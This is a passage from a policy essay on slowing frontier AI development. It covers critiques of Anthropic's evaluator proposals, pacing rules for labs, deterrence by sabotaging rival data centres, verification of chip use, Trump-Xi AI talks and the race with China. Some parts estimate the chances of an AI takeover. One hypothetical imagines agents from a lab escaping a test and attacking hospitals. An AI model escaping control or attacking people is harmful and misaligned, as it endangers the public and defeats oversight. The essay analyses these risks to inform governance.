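Karpf thinks it should not be Amodei, or anyone else who runs a lab. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they became inconvenient. He is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government threatens them with heavy fines if they don't. He argues that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. He expects the arrangement to more closely resemble the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its accountants at Arthur Andersen.

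In his essay, Amodei asked governments to make other frontier labs admit evaluators, and his November principles would put this into law. That answers part of the objection but leaves open who pays the evaluators and who writes the standards. thezvi supports compulsory risk reports but can't see how to write a rule that would be hard for a determined company to game.

Giving the job to the government creates the opposite problem, because officials could misuse the power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. In 2026 a US judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. If officials had also had the power to halt training, they could have declared the company's next model too dangerous, and outsiders might not have been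 able to tell whether they meant it.

Some rules for pacing AI development would be easier for officials to abuse than others. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options. The government could temporarily forbid any improvement in frontier models. It could make labs use, say, 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish. It could bar labs from using a model to help with AI research until nine months after the model finished training. Or it could have independent assessors estimate each lab's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and cap that chance at perhaps 1 per cent a month.

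The group prefers the risk cap in principle, because a lab could go faster whenever it could show that doing so was safe. But it warns that the cap depends on subjective judgements, which a malicious government could use to punish a company it disliked. A rule about computing power applies to every lab equally, and auditors can check it by counting. That is a strong reason to prefer the cruder rule, even though it would sometimes slow labs down when there was little danger.

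None of these rules would require much surveillance of ordinary people, since the auditors would watch a handful of companies. But no single rule would be enough. In an example the group offers with great uncertainty, an unrestricted American intelligence explosion has a 75 per cent chance of ending in an AI takeover, and a good domestic regime reduces that to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China.

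### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival states need no treaty to stop one another from winning. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang had run an ad two months earlier telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". They oppose a Manhattan Project for AGI because China would act before it succeeded.

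Superintelligence Strategy proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for dominance, its rivals would spy on the project and then secretly disrupt its training runs. If that failed, they would target its power supply or data centres, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. This threat is meant to deter states from making the bid. To keep it from starting a war by accident, the paper suggests that governments make the steps of escalation clear beforehand and build data centres far from cities.

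The proposal has the great advantage of working between governments that don't trust each other. Racing is dangerous because rivals fear being at the winner's mercy, and the proposal uses that same fear to discourage racing.

The weakest point of a plan to attack any rival that makes a bid for dominance is detection. Radar can show that a missile is in the air, but a data centre training an AGI may look just like one training an ordinary chatbot, and satellites can't photograph a better algorithm. As an invented example, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance in a given month that a rival is making such a bid. The government's spies would notice a real bid 90 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the months without one. About 85 per cent of their alarms would then be false. A government that acted on every alarm would mostly attack ordinary research, but if it waited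 for certainty it might act too late.

Sabotage risks escalation even when the intelligence behind it is accurate. A state whose data centre has burned down can't be sure that the attack will end there, and it may retaliate against targets unrelated to AI. Sabotage may also delay the project by only a few months before it resumes underground or across dozens of smaller sites. So the threat of sabotage might well discourage an open crash programme, but it would do much less to discourage a state that advanced gradually.

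Deterrence doesn't create a world authority, but it encourages each power to plant spies as deep as possible in the other's companies. Few countries could carry out the threat, so the rest would depend on those that could. Deterrence also wouldn't protect citizens whose own government used AI against them.

### What an agreement would have to check

Amodei thinks an agreement with an authoritarian government must either have strong verification or be so limited that cheating would not bring an existential military advantage. Under that condition, the two sides could start by banning certain dangerous uses of AI, then test models for acute risks and set up a global standards body. A limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement would be more ambitious. He expects a broad limit on the rate of AI development to be much harder, because the reward for breaking it could be enormous.

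To check compliance with a broad limit, each side would have to know where the other's advanced chips were. That is feasible in principle because few factories can make them, so inspectors could register each chip as it left the factory. The register would miss smuggled chips and those that a country made in secret.

The inspectors would also have to find the data centres. The largest use as much electricity as a city and are easy to see from space, but a cluster of a few hundred chips fits in an ordinary building.

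The hardest task would be finding out what the chips were doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The chips' owner would later give inspectors a record of the training, and the inspectors would rerun small parts of it to see whether the snapshots matched. They could do this for a small sample of chips. If a forbidden run used 5 per cent of the registered chips, a random check of 100 would include at least one of them more than 99 per cent of the time, but it would miss any chips that weren't on the register.

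Better algorithms would make all of this harder over time. If the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 64,000 chips to train today will take 1,000 in four years. Inspectors who began with a few dozen giant sites would have to add universities and small companies, and eventually they might need the right to enter almost any building. An agreement meant to protect people from a surveillance state would then need a good deal of surveillance itself. This problem would be worst for a permanent ban. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed one for superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A slowdown of a few years might end before inspections had to spread so far.

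The AI Futures Project's plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes such a slowdown as part of a broader package of policies. In the plan, countries coordinate before they pass serious laws at home, but the group now thinks it may be better to start with domestic rules and extend them abroad. Most of the group's domestic options could also work between countries. The United States could make its rules depend on China's behaviour, tightening them if China adopted something similar and relaxing them if China sped up. Neither side would then have to slow down alone for long, though each would still need to see what the other was doing.

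Countries could build AGI together. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, with its members enforcing a ban on everyone else. No single state would win, and nobody would need to hurry. But the consortium would still be the sole builder, with no competitor to expose its mistakes, and whoever gained control of it would have the monopoly on AGI that racing is meant to prevent. A joint project that let other developers continue would be less dangerous, but it wouldn't end the race.

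### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". They also agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the next exchange would take place by November.

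The channel could be useful. If agents from a Chinese lab escaped during a test and attacked American hospitals, the Chinese government could quickly tell the US that it was an accident and help stop them. But the channel doesn't limit what either country builds. Before the summit, Trump said of superintelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and claimed that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

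Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that their countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Neither government announced inspections or a limit on training.

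Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that chips did not appear in China's account of the meeting. That is a bad sign for any wider agreement, because inspectors would have to start with the chips.

### Whether slowing down hands victory to China

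After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that China wanted to stop American progress because America was far ahead. He put the lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", adding that some people thought it was two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Official measurements show a shorter lead, but if Trump is right, the United States could take most or all of the extra time Amodei wants without falling behind.

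In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by producing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, and that pacing threatens both. China already leads in open-weight models, and people downloaded its Qwen models three billion times in six months. Amodei's safeguards depend on an owner being able to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, which nobody can do once others have downloaded it.

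Leavy is right that strict rules would be hard on American open-weight models, and that poorer countries may come to depend on Chinese ones. But the harm there is lost American sales and influence, and widely shared models make it harder for any one state to control AGI alone. His objection about superintelligence holds only if the slowdown is longer than America's lead and China keeps going at full speed. thezvi also doubts that China would push the frontier very far alone if American labs paused.

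The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, takes the fear of China more seriously than many supporters of a slowdown do. In a 2026 essay he distinguishes "burning a lead", when a lab uses its head start to work on safety, from dropping out of the race and accepting that it will fall behind. A single cautious lab can do either without a central authority. But burning a lead gives the lab only as much time as it is ahead, and dropping out leaves the race to the labs that remain.

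Several builders have to slow down together to get more time. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about domestic regulation, at least compared with the alternatives. He thinks a company whose mistakes could kill everyone should have to make as detailed a case for safety as the builders of a nuclear power station. International restraint is harder, and he worries especially that it could cede ground to authoritarian regimes and that it tends to centralise AI development. This is partly because somebody has to decide which projects may go ahead if the aim is to stop dangerous work but allow safety research.

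He still thinks countries should build the ability to slow down before they know whether they will need it. He writes that if people admit AI might kill everyone unless they slow down, but reject building this ability, they are in effect saying "our plan is to die". But he accepts that the downsides of restraint could become too great even while a serious risk of misalignment remains.

The inequality behind premise 6 shows when that would happen. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a one-year slowdown cuts the chance of losing control from 20 to 12 per cent but raises the chance that an authoritarian state builds AGI first from 10 to 15 per cent. The slowdown is worth it unless the authoritarian victory would be more than 1.6 times as bad as losing control. If better inspections kept the rise to one percentage point, the slowdown would be worth it unless the victory were more than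 eight times as bad.
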